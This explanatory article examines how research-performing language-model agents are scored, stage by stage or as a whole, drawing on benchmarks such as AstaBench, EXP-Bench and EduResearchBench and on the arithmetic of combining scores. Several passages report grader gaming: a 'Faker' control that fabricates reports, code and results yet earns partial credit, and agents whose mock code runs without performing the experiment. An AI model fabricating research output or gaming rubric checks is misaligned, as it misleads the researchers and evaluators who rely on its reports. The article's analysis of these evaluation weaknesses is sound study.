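# Modular and holistic evaluation of language models on multi-stage research tasks

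## Multi-stage research tasks and the ways to score them

Evaluation of language models on research tasks measures how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the work of a researcher, from finding literature to analyzing data and writing up the result. This work happens in stages, or steps, and later stages use the output of earlier ones. An evaluator can judge the whole piece of work at once (holistic evaluation) or score its parts separately (modular evaluation). Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, use both methods. Developers look to the results for clues about what a system must do better to improve its research.

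### A paper on class size, from question to review

Suppose the task is to write a short empirical paper on whether smaller school classes raise test scores. This is hard to answer because pupils are not assigned to small classes at random. A literature search should find a well-known way around this problem in *Using Maimonides' Rule to Estimate the Effect of Class Size* (Angrist and Lavy, 1999). The paper uses the cap of 40 pupils per class in Israeli public schools, the same maximum that the twelfth-century scholar Maimonides proposed. A grade of 40 can be taught as one class, but a 41st pupil forces the school to open a second, which reduces the average class size to 20.5. Comparing grades on either side of such cutoffs separates the effect of class size from most other differences between schools. Angrist and Lavy found that smaller classes raised scores in fourth and fifth grade, but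 not in third.

The search should also turn up the sequel, *Maimonides' Rule Redux*, which twenty years later applied the rule to large Israeli samples from 2002 to 2011 and found no effect of class size. It also found signs of manipulated enrollment figures near the cutoffs. In the next stage, the design, someone who has read both papers would therefore work out enrollment from pupils' birthdays, as the second paper did, instead of trusting the reported figures. The analysis stage turns the design into code and estimates, the draft turns the estimates into an argument, and the review stage is for finding mistakes in the draft.

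The same job can be given to an agent, a language model that acts in steps with tools such as search and code execution. The agent works inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, files and control loop. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, as the AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, so any score for the class-size paper applies to both. In a complete run, the agent carries the project from the question to the reviewed paper, relying on its own literature notes, design and estimates. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the actions, code, data and report.

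An economist could read the finished paper and give it one overall judgement, called a holistic score. Any score for the final result of a complete run is an end-to-end score, whether it comes from a referee or an automatic check of the deliverables. Expert time is expensive, so many benchmarks rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, usually against a list of criteria called a rubric.

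The evaluator could also give the agent the data and a sound design from a published study and ask only for the estimates. This is isolated scoring, which tests one part alone with its inputs supplied. The published design is a gold input, a correct input that replaces whatever the agent would have produced at the earlier stage.

### How the system runs and how the result is reported

Arguments about modular and holistic evaluation tend to merge two choices. One concerns the run: the agent either does the whole project or works on isolated parts. The other concerns the report: the evaluator publishes either one number or several. Neither choice settles the other. For the class-size paper, the combinations look like this:

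| | One number | Several numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete run** | An economist gives the finished paper 2 out of 6 | Graders mark the agent's own literature review, design, estimates and draft |
| **Isolated parts** | The evaluator averages the marks from separate tests of searching, coding and reviewing | The evaluator publishes each of those marks |

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) belongs in the top left. It had researchers behind two original papers review the agents' papers on a machine-learning conference's scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept"). One paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The reviewers' reasons included poorly motivated experiments and impenetrable prose, but the scores alone don't convey them. A single number doesn't have to depend on judgement. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on 97 scientific workflows, in fields from quantum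 chemistry to life science, and its main result was the share that passed a task-specific grader.

A complete run can also yield a score for each stage. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine systems up to 72 hours to take a neuroscience project through seven stages, from literature review to finished paper. Each stage built on the system's own earlier files, and LLM judges scored each one. On average, the systems scored 60.9 out of 100 for design and planning, 42.2 for running the experiments, and 45.7 for analysis and writing.

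*AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores isolated parts of research separately. Models judge whether an equation in a paper is correct, design experiments for a research idea, look for weaknesses in submitted papers, and pick out unreliable passages in human reviews. Lou and colleagues deliberately kept these tasks apart so that each has a clear input and expected output. In a test closer to the class-size paper, Serafin Grundl gave AI agents and human economists the same causal inference tasks, which cover only the analysis stage. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the two groups generally reached similar median estimates, but the human estimates had wider tails.

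The remaining combination averages separate tests into one figure. A module is any part of research work that a benchmark scores separately, whether or not it is a step in a chain. An overall score is a number computed by combining module scores. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gave its best agent an overall score of 53.0, the mean of 62.2 for understanding literature, 47.6 for code, 33.2 for data analysis and 68.8 for end-to-end discovery. The papers the agent finds in one test do not affect the data it analyzes in another. The benchmark is not quite a pure example of this combination, because its end-to-end category consists of complete runs.

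Benchmarks often fall into more than one cell. The benchmark by Jiang and colleagues falls into all four, because they also ran each stage separately from inputs derived from the original paper and combined the stage scores into one overview score. Evaluators still have considerable freedom in how they score a fixed set of runs. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 40 complete runs by a single system. The system satisfied 82% of the rubric items, but it satisfied every item on only four of the 40 tasks (10%).

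Isolation is also a matter of degree. In *ARE-bench* (2026), an agent takes over one step of a real researcher's ongoing project. It must follow the researcher's earlier decisions, and the folder still contains outdated files and failed attempts. The agent's inputs therefore come from the researcher's unfinished work, rather than from gold inputs or its own earlier steps. For the class-size paper, the agent might find two enrollment files and have to work out which one the researcher had abandoned. A test with a tidy folder would remove this part of the difficulty. The strongest of seven models met every requirement on 66.2% of tasks.

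*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses "holistic" to mean broad. Its benchmark covers 16 core scenarios and seven categories of metric, and reports results for nearly every pairing of scenario and metric. Bragg and colleagues use the word in much the same way. The word means almost the opposite in "holistic score", which is a single judgement not built from separate marks.

### Steps, qualities and components

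"Module" causes more trouble, because evaluators apply it, or near-synonyms, to at least three different things.

Some modules are steps in a workflow, like the literature search and the design of the class-size paper. An evaluator can replace a step's output with a better one and see how this affects later steps.

Some scoring criteria are qualities of a text, such as coherence. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) used a model to grade economics papers on six dimensions, including robustness checks, data quality and clarity of writing, all from the finished manuscript. A low mark for clarity may be fair, but clarity and coherence are not outputs that the analysis stage produces for the writing stage, so an evaluator cannot replace them with correct versions.

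The agent itself also has components. *ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu et al., 2025) describes a research agent as three functions applied in turn. A planner π turns the question into a list of sub-tasks, a retriever ρ turns the list into evidence, and a reasoner σ turns the evidence into a report, so the whole agent is σ ∘ ρ ∘ π. Here each component corresponds to one step, but in many agents it does not. The same retriever might serve both the literature search and, days later, the search for a data set. A low score for "planning" could therefore mean either that the agent designs poor studies or that its planner component splits requests badly, and these problems need different fixes.

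### Weak modules and bottlenecks

The argument for modular evaluation is that a single score hides weak modules and that separate scores reveal bottlenecks. A weak module is one on which a system scores low compared with its other modules. A bottleneck is the stage whose improvement would most raise the quality of the final result. Yue, Di and colleagues (2026) make the argument most clearly in *EduResearchBench*, a benchmark of educational research writing, where they object that aggregate scores "often obscure specific capability bottlenecks." *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) similarly objects that a single figure for a complete run can show that the run failed, but not why, where or how.

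The first part of the claim follows almost from arithmetic alone. The AstaBench agent scored 53.0 overall but 33.2 in data analysis, and an agent that scored 53.0 in every area would have the same overall score.

A system's module scores can show that a module is weak, but not that it is a bottleneck. Identifying a bottleneck requires knowing how the final paper would change if one stage improved, and the scores don't include that comparison.

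The class-size paper shows how a flaw's effect on the stage scores can differ from its effect on the result. Suppose the agent's search misses *Maimonides' Rule Redux*. A strict grader marks down both the literature review and the design, which now relies on the reported enrollment figures. Yet *Maimonides' Rule Redux* corrected for manipulation of those figures and still obtained precisely estimated zeros. With the same data, repairing the search would make the agent's paper better informed and easier to defend, but would probably change its central estimate very little. A single coding error in an otherwise excellent analysis could reverse that estimate.

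A low score at one stage can also result from errors in an earlier one. Guo and colleagues note that when a retriever returns the wrong papers, the fault may lie in the plan it received. Jiang and colleagues measured a similar effect in three of their systems. When inputs derived from papers replaced the systems' own earlier work, scores for running the experiments rose by 19 to 31 points, so part of what looked like weak execution came from earlier stages. Other faults belong to no single stage. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that the most important failure is the unverified handoff, as when code runs without error but implements the wrong algorithm and the next stage uses its output without checking it.

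Even the ranking of modules from weak to strong is less reliable than it looks, because the same score can mean different things on different tests. On the equation task of Lou and colleagues, the best models scored around 46%, not far above the 40% that random guessing gets. A score of 46% on a demanding rubric for experimental design could be respectable.

Li's study of economics papers infers a bottleneck from a gap in scores. It compared 912 AI-written papers with 41 published by human economists, scoring ideas and execution separately. The human papers led by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and 0.90 on execution. Li attributes about 71% of the quality difference to ideas and calls ideation the primary bottleneck. But 71% is 2.23 divided by the sum of the two gaps, so it reflects how far the AI papers trail on each scale, not how much each scale matters to the verdict on a whole paper.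 The study also had a model compare complete papers in pairs in a tournament, where standing correlated more strongly with execution (a rank correlation of 0.398) than with ideas (0.216). This doesn't establish that execution is the bottleneck either. Models from the same family judged both the tournament and the execution scores, which may have inflated that correlation, and no correlation shows what would happen if the ideas improved. Testing that would require giving the agents better ideas and rerunning the remaining stages.

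### What depends on the difference

Which score to use when choosing a model depends on the job. An economist who wants help only with the literature search can use the score for that module, but one who wants to delegate the whole class-size paper needs results from complete runs. The choice is often between a frontier model, which is one of the most capable available at the time and usually closed, and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The open-weight model may be good enough at a particular stage even if its overall score is much lower.

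*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses an image-captioning system that described a picture as "A blender sitting on top of a cake." One component had detected a blender that was not there, another had built an implausible sentence around it, and no component had compensated for the others' mistakes. Developers with a limited budget must decide which component to fix first. If they choose the one with the lowest score, they can end up spending the money on a module that was not limiting the system's performance.

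Forecasts of automation depend on the same difference. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents solved several large stages of a scientific analysis when given each one separately. When asked to do the whole analysis, they failed in a different way, through lapses of attention over the length of the task. Good scores on individual stages are decent evidence that scientists will soon hand over those stages, but much weaker evidence that a project will run from question to paper without a scientist.

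## What is lost when stages are combined into one score

Suppose an evaluator counts how often two systems succeed at the literature search, design, analysis and draft across many papers like the one on class size. System A succeeds at 90% of its searches, designs and drafts, but at only 30% of its analyses. System B succeeds 75% of the time at every stage. Both systems average 75%, but an economist who needs finished papers would probably find one more useful than the other. How different their overall scores are depends on the formula used to combine the four rates.

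### Five formulas

The success rates at the n stages are p₁ to pₙ. The table shows the results of five common formulas for A, B, and a version of A whose success rate in analysis has risen from 0.3 to 0.6. The weighted mean gives analysis a weight of 0.4 and every other stage 0.2.

| | Formula | A | B | A, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic mean** | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.825 |
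| **Weighted mean** | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.780 |
| **Geometric mean** | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.684 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| **Minimum** | the lowest of p₁, …, pₙ | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| **Product** | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.219 | 0.316 | 0.437 |

With the arithmetic mean, each point gained in one stage offsets a point lost in another, so A's excellent searches, designs and drafts fully make up for its poor analyses.

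A weighted mean also lets gains in one stage offset losses in another, but the weights determine how large the gains must be. With the weights above, a system needs 20 extra points in drafting to offset 10 lost in analysis. The choice of weights can decide which system wins. In *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) scored agents at 0.6 times workflow completion plus 0.4 times biological correctness. Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.459 and Reflexion scored 0.411. Reflexion was better at completing workflows (0.545 against 0.499) but much worse at the biology (0.209 against 0.398), so it would have won only if workflow completion had a weight above about 0.8. These figures are estimates converted from a shorter test. The paper reports both parts of the score, so readers can recalculate it with different weights.

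With the geometric mean, if the rate at one stage halves, the rate at another has to double to compensate, and a zero at any stage makes the whole score zero. With the minimum, strong stages can't compensate for the weakest one. B still beats the improved A by this measure because A's three strong stages don't affect its score.

For systems with the same number of stages, the product gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, but it is easier to interpret. If stages succeed independently of each other, the product is the share of papers in which every stage succeeds. A would succeed at all four stages in 21.9% of papers, and B in 31.6%. Doubling A's success rate in analysis raises its arithmetic mean by only 7.5 points but doubles its product to 43.7%. The product also shrinks as projects get longer. A system that succeeds 90% of the time at each stage completes 66% of four-stage projects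 and 35% of ten-stage ones, while its arithmetic mean stays at 90%.

The formulas lead to different advice about what to fix. Suppose A's developers can add 10 points to either the search or the analysis. The mean rises to 0.775 either way. The product rises to 0.243 if they perfect the search and to 0.292 if they improve the analysis. In general, a gain of a given size raises the product most at the stage with the lowest rate. Choosing a stage to fix by the product therefore assumes that the weakest module is the bottleneck. That may be wrong if 10 points in analysis are much harder to achieve than 10 points in search, or if some failures barely affect the final paper, as with the missed sequel on class size.

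The product also doesn't show which stage is weak. It is 0.219 whether the score of 0.3 is for the analysis or the search, and it would be the same if all four stages scored 0.684. A developer who knew only that A completes 21.9% of its papers would have no reason to improve the analysis first.

Averages on real benchmarks lose the same information. Bragg and colleagues tested ReAct, a simple agent that reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. It scored 31.6 overall on AstaBench with either GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini. But GPT-4.1 scored higher on understanding literature (46.4 against 36.5), and GPT-5 mini scored much higher on code (50.5 against 32.4). The geometric means, 29.8 and 28.1, differ slightly but don't show either gap.

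### When stages do not succeed independently

The exact probability that every stage succeeds is the success rate of the first stage, times the success rate of the second among runs where the first succeeded, times the success rate of the third among runs where both succeeded, and so on. The simple product uses each stage's overall success rate instead. The two agree if success at one stage doesn't change the chances of success at later stages, which is unlikely in a research project.

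Without that assumption, the stage rates only set limits on the share of fully successful runs. With n stages, that share cannot exceed the lowest stage rate or fall below the sum of the rates minus n − 1, or below zero if that figure is negative. The range is 0 to 30% for A and 0 to 75% for B, so B's product of 31.6% is only one of many possible values.

When tasks differ in difficulty, the true completion rate is higher than the product of the stage rates. Suppose B succeeds at every stage on the easy half of its papers, but only 50% of the time at each stage on the hard half. Its average success rate at each stage is still 75%, but it completes all the easy papers and about 6% of the hard ones. That is 53% overall, compared with the 31.6% given by the product.

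Success rates are harder to calculate when errors lead to further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) starts with the simplest case, in which a task has t independent steps, each with the same success rate p, and the model never corrects a mistake. The model then completes the task with probability pᵗ, which falls to one half at about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the task that the model can complete half the time ten times as long.

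The same arithmetic helps interpret sudden jumps in benchmark scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific tasks, while Fable 5 scored 24.7% (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*). If every task consisted of ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 87% to 94% would be enough to produce this jump.

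Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to whole numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

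To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect when the history had no errors, but got worse when it did. For Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

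This effect may matter less for research agents than it did for the simpler models of 2025, since the strongest models now usually reason before they act. But research stages also depend on each other in a way that is harder to remove, because later stages use the results of earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total, but an agent that runs flawless regressions on the wrong enrollment file still gets the wrong estimate, however well it reasons.

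Recovery has the opposite effect. If a system notices and repairs a share r of its failures at a stage, its success rate there rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. If both systems repair half of their failures at every stage, A's product rises from 0.219 to 0.557 and B's from 0.316 to 0.586, which closes most of the gap between them. A published stage score includes repairs only if the grader marks the work after they are made. For example, a correction that the agent makes to its analysis while drafting counts if the grader marks the final files, but not if the grader marks the first version of the analysis.

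Repairs do not always lead to a high score. Qiushi Engine, the system that Li and colleagues studied, labels some of the steps in its log as repairs. One run had 25 repairs and satisfied all 16 rubric items, while another had 22, mostly to get the basic system working, and satisfied 10 of 15. Across the 40 runs, the share of steps spent on repair had a weak positive correlation with the score (0.24), which could just reflect differences between the tasks.

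### Steps completed and tasks completed

AstaBench's end-to-end category lets readers compare the average share of steps an agent completed with the share of tasks in which it completed every step. The category has two benchmarks, E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard, with 40 test tasks each. For E2E-Bench, Bragg and colleagues used a language model to generate research ideas from pairs of highly cited computational linguistics papers. They simplified and ranked the ideas automatically, and experts then removed or repaired the infeasible ones. E2E-Bench-Hard uses a different idea generator and skips the simplification.

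Each task gives the agent a research idea and a detailed description of how to test it. For example, one task is to test whether prompts that work well for large language models also improve smaller ones. The agent has to write the code, run the experiment and submit a report with the code and other outputs, such as result files. Each task has its own rubric, which lists the required steps, typically 10 to 15. An LLM judge checks each step against everything submitted. The main score is the average share of steps completed.

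| | E2E-Bench: steps completed | E2E-Bench: tasks with every step completed | Hard: steps completed | Hard: tasks with every step completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asta Panda** | 70.5% | 0% | 68.2% | 3% |
| **Asta CodeScientist** | 65.3% | 5% | 64.5% | 3% |
| **Faker** | 39.2% | 0% | 25.4% | 0% |

Bragg and colleagues explain the gap by multiplying the success rates of the steps. At 70% per step, an agent would complete all ten steps of a task about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The actual figures are close to that, but they rest on very few completed tasks, since 5% of 40 tasks is two. On E2E-Bench, the agent that completed two tasks in full had a lower average than the agent that completed none.

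Faker is a control that prompts a language model to make up a report, code and results without doing any of the research. It still passed 39.2% of the steps on E2E-Bench, though it never completed a whole task. An agent's average can therefore include a fair amount of credit for work that only looks plausible.

Averages have since risen substantially. On the E2E-Bench-Hard leaderboard of September 4, 2026, Qiushi Engine led with 81.6%, using a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The next entry, a customized ReAct agent with Claude Opus 4.7, had 65.5%. Li and colleagues compare Qiushi Engine's 10% of fully completed tasks with the 3% in the original AstaBench paper, but the comparison is somewhat unreliable because Asta Panda averaged 68.2% in that paper and 56.5% on the September leaderboard, which suggests that the scoring changed.

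The article by Li and colleagues lists how many items each task had and how many the system satisfied, which allows a rough test of whether success on one item is independent of success on the others. If it were, and every item had the system's overall success rate of 82.1%, the expected number of complete tasks would be about 3.5, and the actual number was four. Multiplying the item success rates therefore predicts the number of complete tasks well here, although with so few complete tasks a moderate departure from independence would be hard to detect.

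In individual runs, one problem can make the agent fail several items. One task required the agent to extract information about medication with both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, but neither model was available. The agent failed six of the 13 items, including the statistical tests and the comparison of model sizes, because they needed those models. A developer who treated the six failures as separate weaknesses would miss their shared cause.

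One improvement can change the two measures by very different amounts. By the same counts, Qiushi Engine missed exactly one item on each of eight tasks. If it had satisfied those eight items, its average would have risen by 1.5 points, to 83.1%, but its share of complete tasks would have tripled to 30%.

The share of complete tasks is not necessarily a better measure of research quality than the average score. One of the eight near misses was a study of hidden triggers that attackers plant in training data. The agent satisfied 16 of 17 items and honestly reported that the attack had been too weak to show the expected effect. The item it missed was varying how much of the data was poisoned. A reviewer might ask for that experiment without considering the paper a failure. Requiring every item treats this omission the same as missing half the rubric. Averaging has a similar problem, because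 it treats a missing dataset the same as a missing robustness check.

The drop from partial to complete success was even steeper on *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), though it tested models from early 2025 that are now far behind. The benchmark has 461 tasks built from 51 machine-learning papers. The agent received a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It had to design the experiment, write and run the missing code, and draw a conclusion. The best performer, the coding agent OpenHands with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 18.4% for design, 20.3% for implementation and 21.0% for conclusions. All three were fully correct on 1.4% of tasks, or 0.5% when the code also had to run.

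Multiplying the three partial scores gives 0.8%, less than the 1.4% the agent achieved. The partial scores also overstate how often the agent got a whole stage right, because it earns partial credit for meeting some of the design criteria. The agent therefore seems to have been more likely to succeed at one stage of a task when it succeeded at the others, which would happen if some tasks were easier. However, this is based on few successes, since 1.4% is only about six tasks.

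With Amazon's Nova Pro model, the dependence may have gone the other way. OpenHands scored 19.5% for implementation with this model, and its code ran on 26.8% of the tasks checked. If the two were independent, about 5% of tasks would have had code that was both appropriate and working, but none did. Kon and colleagues point out that mock code can run without carrying out the experiment. The check covered only 56 tasks, so the absence could also be due to chance.

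Kon and colleagues also added the requirements one at a time. Across all the agents, the average score was 20.6% when they applied only a check for forbidden shortcuts, such as invented data. It fell to 3.7% when they also required a correct design and conclusion, to 0.4% when they added implementation, and to 0.2% when they added execution. The largest drop does not necessarily identify the bottleneck, because the size of each drop depends on the order of the checks. If they had checked implementation first, that check would have excluded many of the runs that failed on design or conclusions.

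### When one part rules the average

An average can hide the result that matters most to the user. Yang and colleagues also ran agents on BioAgent Bench, a set of ten bioinformatics tasks. A ReAct agent completed 86% of the steps and reached a final result on nine of the ten tasks, but the result was correct on only two. The mean of these three rates, 0.65, obscures how rarely the agent was correct. Another agent, Biomni, completed 95% of the steps, only nine percentage points more, but got eight results right, four times as many.

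An average can also depend almost entirely on one part. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a run on its benchmark, AutoResearchEval, in which an agent was given six problems involving physical equations. For each one, it had to recover the physical quantities behind observed solutions. The score was the improvement over a reference method, so a positive score meant the agent had beaten the reference. On the agent's fourth attempt, the scores were +0.93, +0.50, +0.50, +0.38, −2.38 and −12.1. The agent beat the reference on four of the six problems, but its mean score was −2.03.

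Without the −12.1, the mean would have been almost exactly zero. The median of all six scores was +0.44. One part can dominate the mean because the scale has no lower limit, and the worst score on the first attempt was −56.5. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so one stage out of six can change their mean by at most 0.17. The geometric mean and the product would not help with the equation scores, since neither makes sense when some scores are negative.

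In its log, the agent identified the score of −12.1, on an equation for flow through porous material, as the dominant term in the mean. After one more unsuccessful attempt, it decided that the data did not allow much improvement. It then worked on a problem where it was already ahead of the reference and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the mean only from −2.03 to −1.96, whereas halving the shortfall on the flow problem would have raised it by about 1.

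*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* treats this as misplaced effort, which seems right if the goal was to raise the mean. The agent may have been correct that little improvement was left, but it had already cut the shortfall from 56.5 to 12.1. The flow problem would not have mattered to a user who needed a solution to one of the other equations. None of the six problems used another's output, so the worst score could dominate the average without affecting the rest of the work.

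## EduResearchBench: scoring research writing in six modules

Yue and colleagues published EduResearchBench in February 2026 as an alternative to single scores for research writing. They object that a low overall mark could mean that a model knows too little about education, or that it knows the subject but can't follow citation rules or define its variables. Their benchmark therefore divides education research into six modules and 24 smaller "atomic" tasks:

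| Module | Tasks |
|---|---|
| **Topic recommendation** | Extract current "hotspots"; analyze trends; explore emerging areas; recommend a specific topic |
| **Quantitative research** | Structure and hypotheses; variables and their measurement; sampling and procedures; reliability and validity; statistics in standard format |
| **Qualitative research** | Detailed ("thick") description; account of the analysis; findings; statement of trustworthiness |
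| **Policy analysis** | Extract a policy's structure; effects on stakeholders; interpretation of terms; evaluation and recommendations |
| **Theory and survey writing** | Argument structure; core concepts; critique of theories; integration and innovation; contribution to education |
| **Peer review** | Language quality; structure and logical flow |

In the last of these tasks, the model receives the full text of an education paper and writes a report in five parts. The first part identifies the paper's sections and states the main claim and evidence of each. The second maps the argument, noting, for example, that claim A1 supports claim A2, and marks weak or missing support. The third lists gaps in the logic, giving the location of each, the reason it is a problem and a suggested repair. The fourth assesses whether each section serves its purpose, and the fifth rates the paper's coherence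 and lists the three most urgent revisions.

An LLM judge reads the paper and the report, and grades only the report. It gives the report 1 to 5 points on each of five criteria, such as whether it identifies the claims correctly and explains the gaps in depth. The judge converts the total into a final score from 1 to 5. A good report on the class-size paper would include an objection if the draft never explained why the cap of 40 pupils allows a causal conclusion. It could easily miss a coding error, because the model that writes it sees the paper but not the code.

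### How the test was built

Human experts wrote and revised a prompt template for each of the 24 tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash then used the templates to turn academic literature and public data into questions with answers. Two other models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, critiqued each answer and scored it from 1 to 5. Yue and colleagues started with 55,493 raw samples and kept those with answers that scored at least 4, which left a training set of 11,357 pairs.

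The test set is a separate sample of 5,300 items, spread across the tasks. For the main results, the researchers removed the reference answers and had each model respond once to each item. The same two judges again critiqued each response and scored it from 1 to 5, and the item's score was the average of the two.

### What the scores show

Yue and colleagues tested two closed models, two general open-weight models and four models adapted for writing or education, including their own, EduWrite.

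| Model | Topic | Quantitative | Qualitative | Policy | Theory and survey | Review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 3.96 | 3.12 | 3.65 | 3.58 | 3.63 | 4.03 | 3.63 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 3.82 | 2.92 | 3.45 | 3.36 | 3.21 | 4.07 | 3.34 |
| **Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct** | 3.28 | 2.72 | 3.01 | 2.62 | 2.42 | 3.41 | 2.90 |
| **Llama-3-70B-Instruct** | 2.81 | 2.51 | 2.67 | 2.34 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.46 |
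| **WritingBench (Qwen2.5-7B)** | 3.00 | 2.19 | 2.33 | 2.62 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.44 |
| **LongWriter (GLM4-9B)** | 2.43 | 2.27 | 2.55 | 2.26 | 1.77 | 2.62 | 2.34 |
| **InnoSpark-72B** | 3.17 | 2.75 | 3.06 | 2.98 | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.97 |
| **EduWrite (30B)** | 3.72 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.32 | 2.74 | 3.33 | 3.20 |

GPT-5 has the highest overall score, 3.63, but it scores 4.03 on reviewing and only 3.12 on quantitative research. Yue and colleagues take such differences as evidence that research writing involves more than one skill and needs modular evaluation. They also suggest that reviewing is easier to master than writing about methods.

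EduResearchBench claims that quantitative research is the hardest module for every model, but in its table only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash score lowest there. The other six models score lowest on theory and survey writing, which also has a lower average across all eight models (2.44) than quantitative research (2.67). As support, the paper says GPT-5 scored at least 4.04 on reviewing, topics and policy, but the table gives 4.03, 3.96 and 3.58.

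The modules are also hard to compare because the Chinese test covers all six, while the English one omits theory and survey writing as well as reviewing. On the Chinese tasks alone, Gemini also scores lowest on theory and survey writing (3.20, against 3.26 for quantitative research), so GPT-5 is the only model that scores lowest on quantitative research. On the English tasks, the six models other than GPT-5 and Gemini score lowest on qualitative research. A developer of an open-weight model who relied on the paper's conclusion could therefore start with the wrong module, even if they only wanted to raise the model's lowest score. GPT-5's gap between reviewing and quantitative research is just as large on the Chinese tasks alone, so the mix of languages does not explain it.

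Gemini's overall score also appears slightly too low. The paper's appendix lists scores separately for each judge and language. On the Chinese tasks, Doubao's six module scores for Gemini average 4.03, but the appendix gives an overall score of 3.80. For DeepSeek's scores on the same tasks, the researchers weighted Gemini's modules by their number of tasks but used simple averages for the other models. Treating Gemini like the other models would raise its overall score from 3.34 to about 3.43. It would still rank second, but the gap between it and GPT-5 would shrink by about a third.

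### EduWrite and staged training

Yue and colleagues made EduWrite by training an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the 11,357 question-answer pairs. EduWrite scored 3.20 overall, ahead of two models with 72 billion parameters, InnoSpark (2.97) and Qwen-2.5 (2.90). The researchers conclude that in a specialized field, good data and training in stages matter more than model size.

The table isn't enough to separate these explanations from others. It has no score for Qwen3-30B-A3B before the extra training, so some of EduWrite's lead over Qwen-2.5 could come from starting with a newer model. EduWrite's training also used questions from the same templates as the test, and answers that the two judges had rated highly.

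Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this kind of overlap circularity, in which an evaluator influences how developers build a system and then grades the result. They used an LLM evaluator to reorder the results of search systems from a 2024 competition, and human assessors agreed that the results had improved. But when the same evaluator graded the reordered results, it gave twelve systems more than 0.95 out of 1, while scores based on human judgements ranged from 0.68 to 0.72. EduWrite's training may likewise have produced a real improvement that the judges overstate.

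EduResearchBench also compares training EduWrite on everything at once with training it in two stages, first on basic tasks and then on more advanced or broader ones. Staged training raised the overall score from 3.63 to 3.81. Both scores come from Doubao alone, apparently on the Chinese tasks, and leave out theory and survey writing, so the 3.81 is not comparable with EduWrite's 3.20 in the main table.

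This experiment makes a better case for module scores than the comparison of eight models does. Policy analysis improved from 3.49 to 4.19, while quantitative research went only from 3.07 to 3.08. A developer who saw only the overall gain of 0.18 would miss this difference. Yue and colleagues say that quantitative research "remains a bottleneck", but the experiment shows only that the module is weak and that this training didn't help it.

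### Modules that are not stages

Topic recommendation and peer review belong near the beginning and end of a research project, while quantitative research, qualitative research and policy analysis are mostly alternative kinds of study, not successive steps. The class-size paper needs hypotheses, variables and statistics, but not a detailed description of life in one classroom, so a model's weakness at writing one would not make the paper worse. Some projects combine two of these approaches, but few need all three. The overall score is therefore partly an average over different kinds of paper.

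The tasks within the quantitative module are closer to stages. A researcher forms hypotheses, decides how to measure the variables, plans the sample, checks the measures and reports the statistics. Yue and colleagues say they score all 24 tasks, but they report results only for the six modules. Readers therefore can't tell whether GPT-5's score of 3.12 reflects poor hypotheses, poor statistical reporting or moderate weakness throughout, although the benchmark was supposed to make such distinctions possible.

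Even these tasks are separate, because none takes another's output as its input. A model doesn't have to design a study of an unworkable topic it recommended, or interpret results from a bad measure it chose. The models write about research without carrying it out, and none produces a complete paper.

EduResearchBench scores every writing task in isolation, which is a reasonable way to find out which tasks a model does well. But it has no complete papers to score, so it can't test the claim that end-to-end scoring hides bottlenecks. It shows only that the module scores are uneven and that averaging them conceals this.

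### The writers and judges of the test

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the two top scorers, helped write the test. Research on other tasks suggests this gives them some advantage. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts for a translation test, translate them and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average. When an independent program did the grading, each model still did better on its own texts, but by 0.09 to 0.24 of a place in a ranking of three, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 when the model also did the grading.

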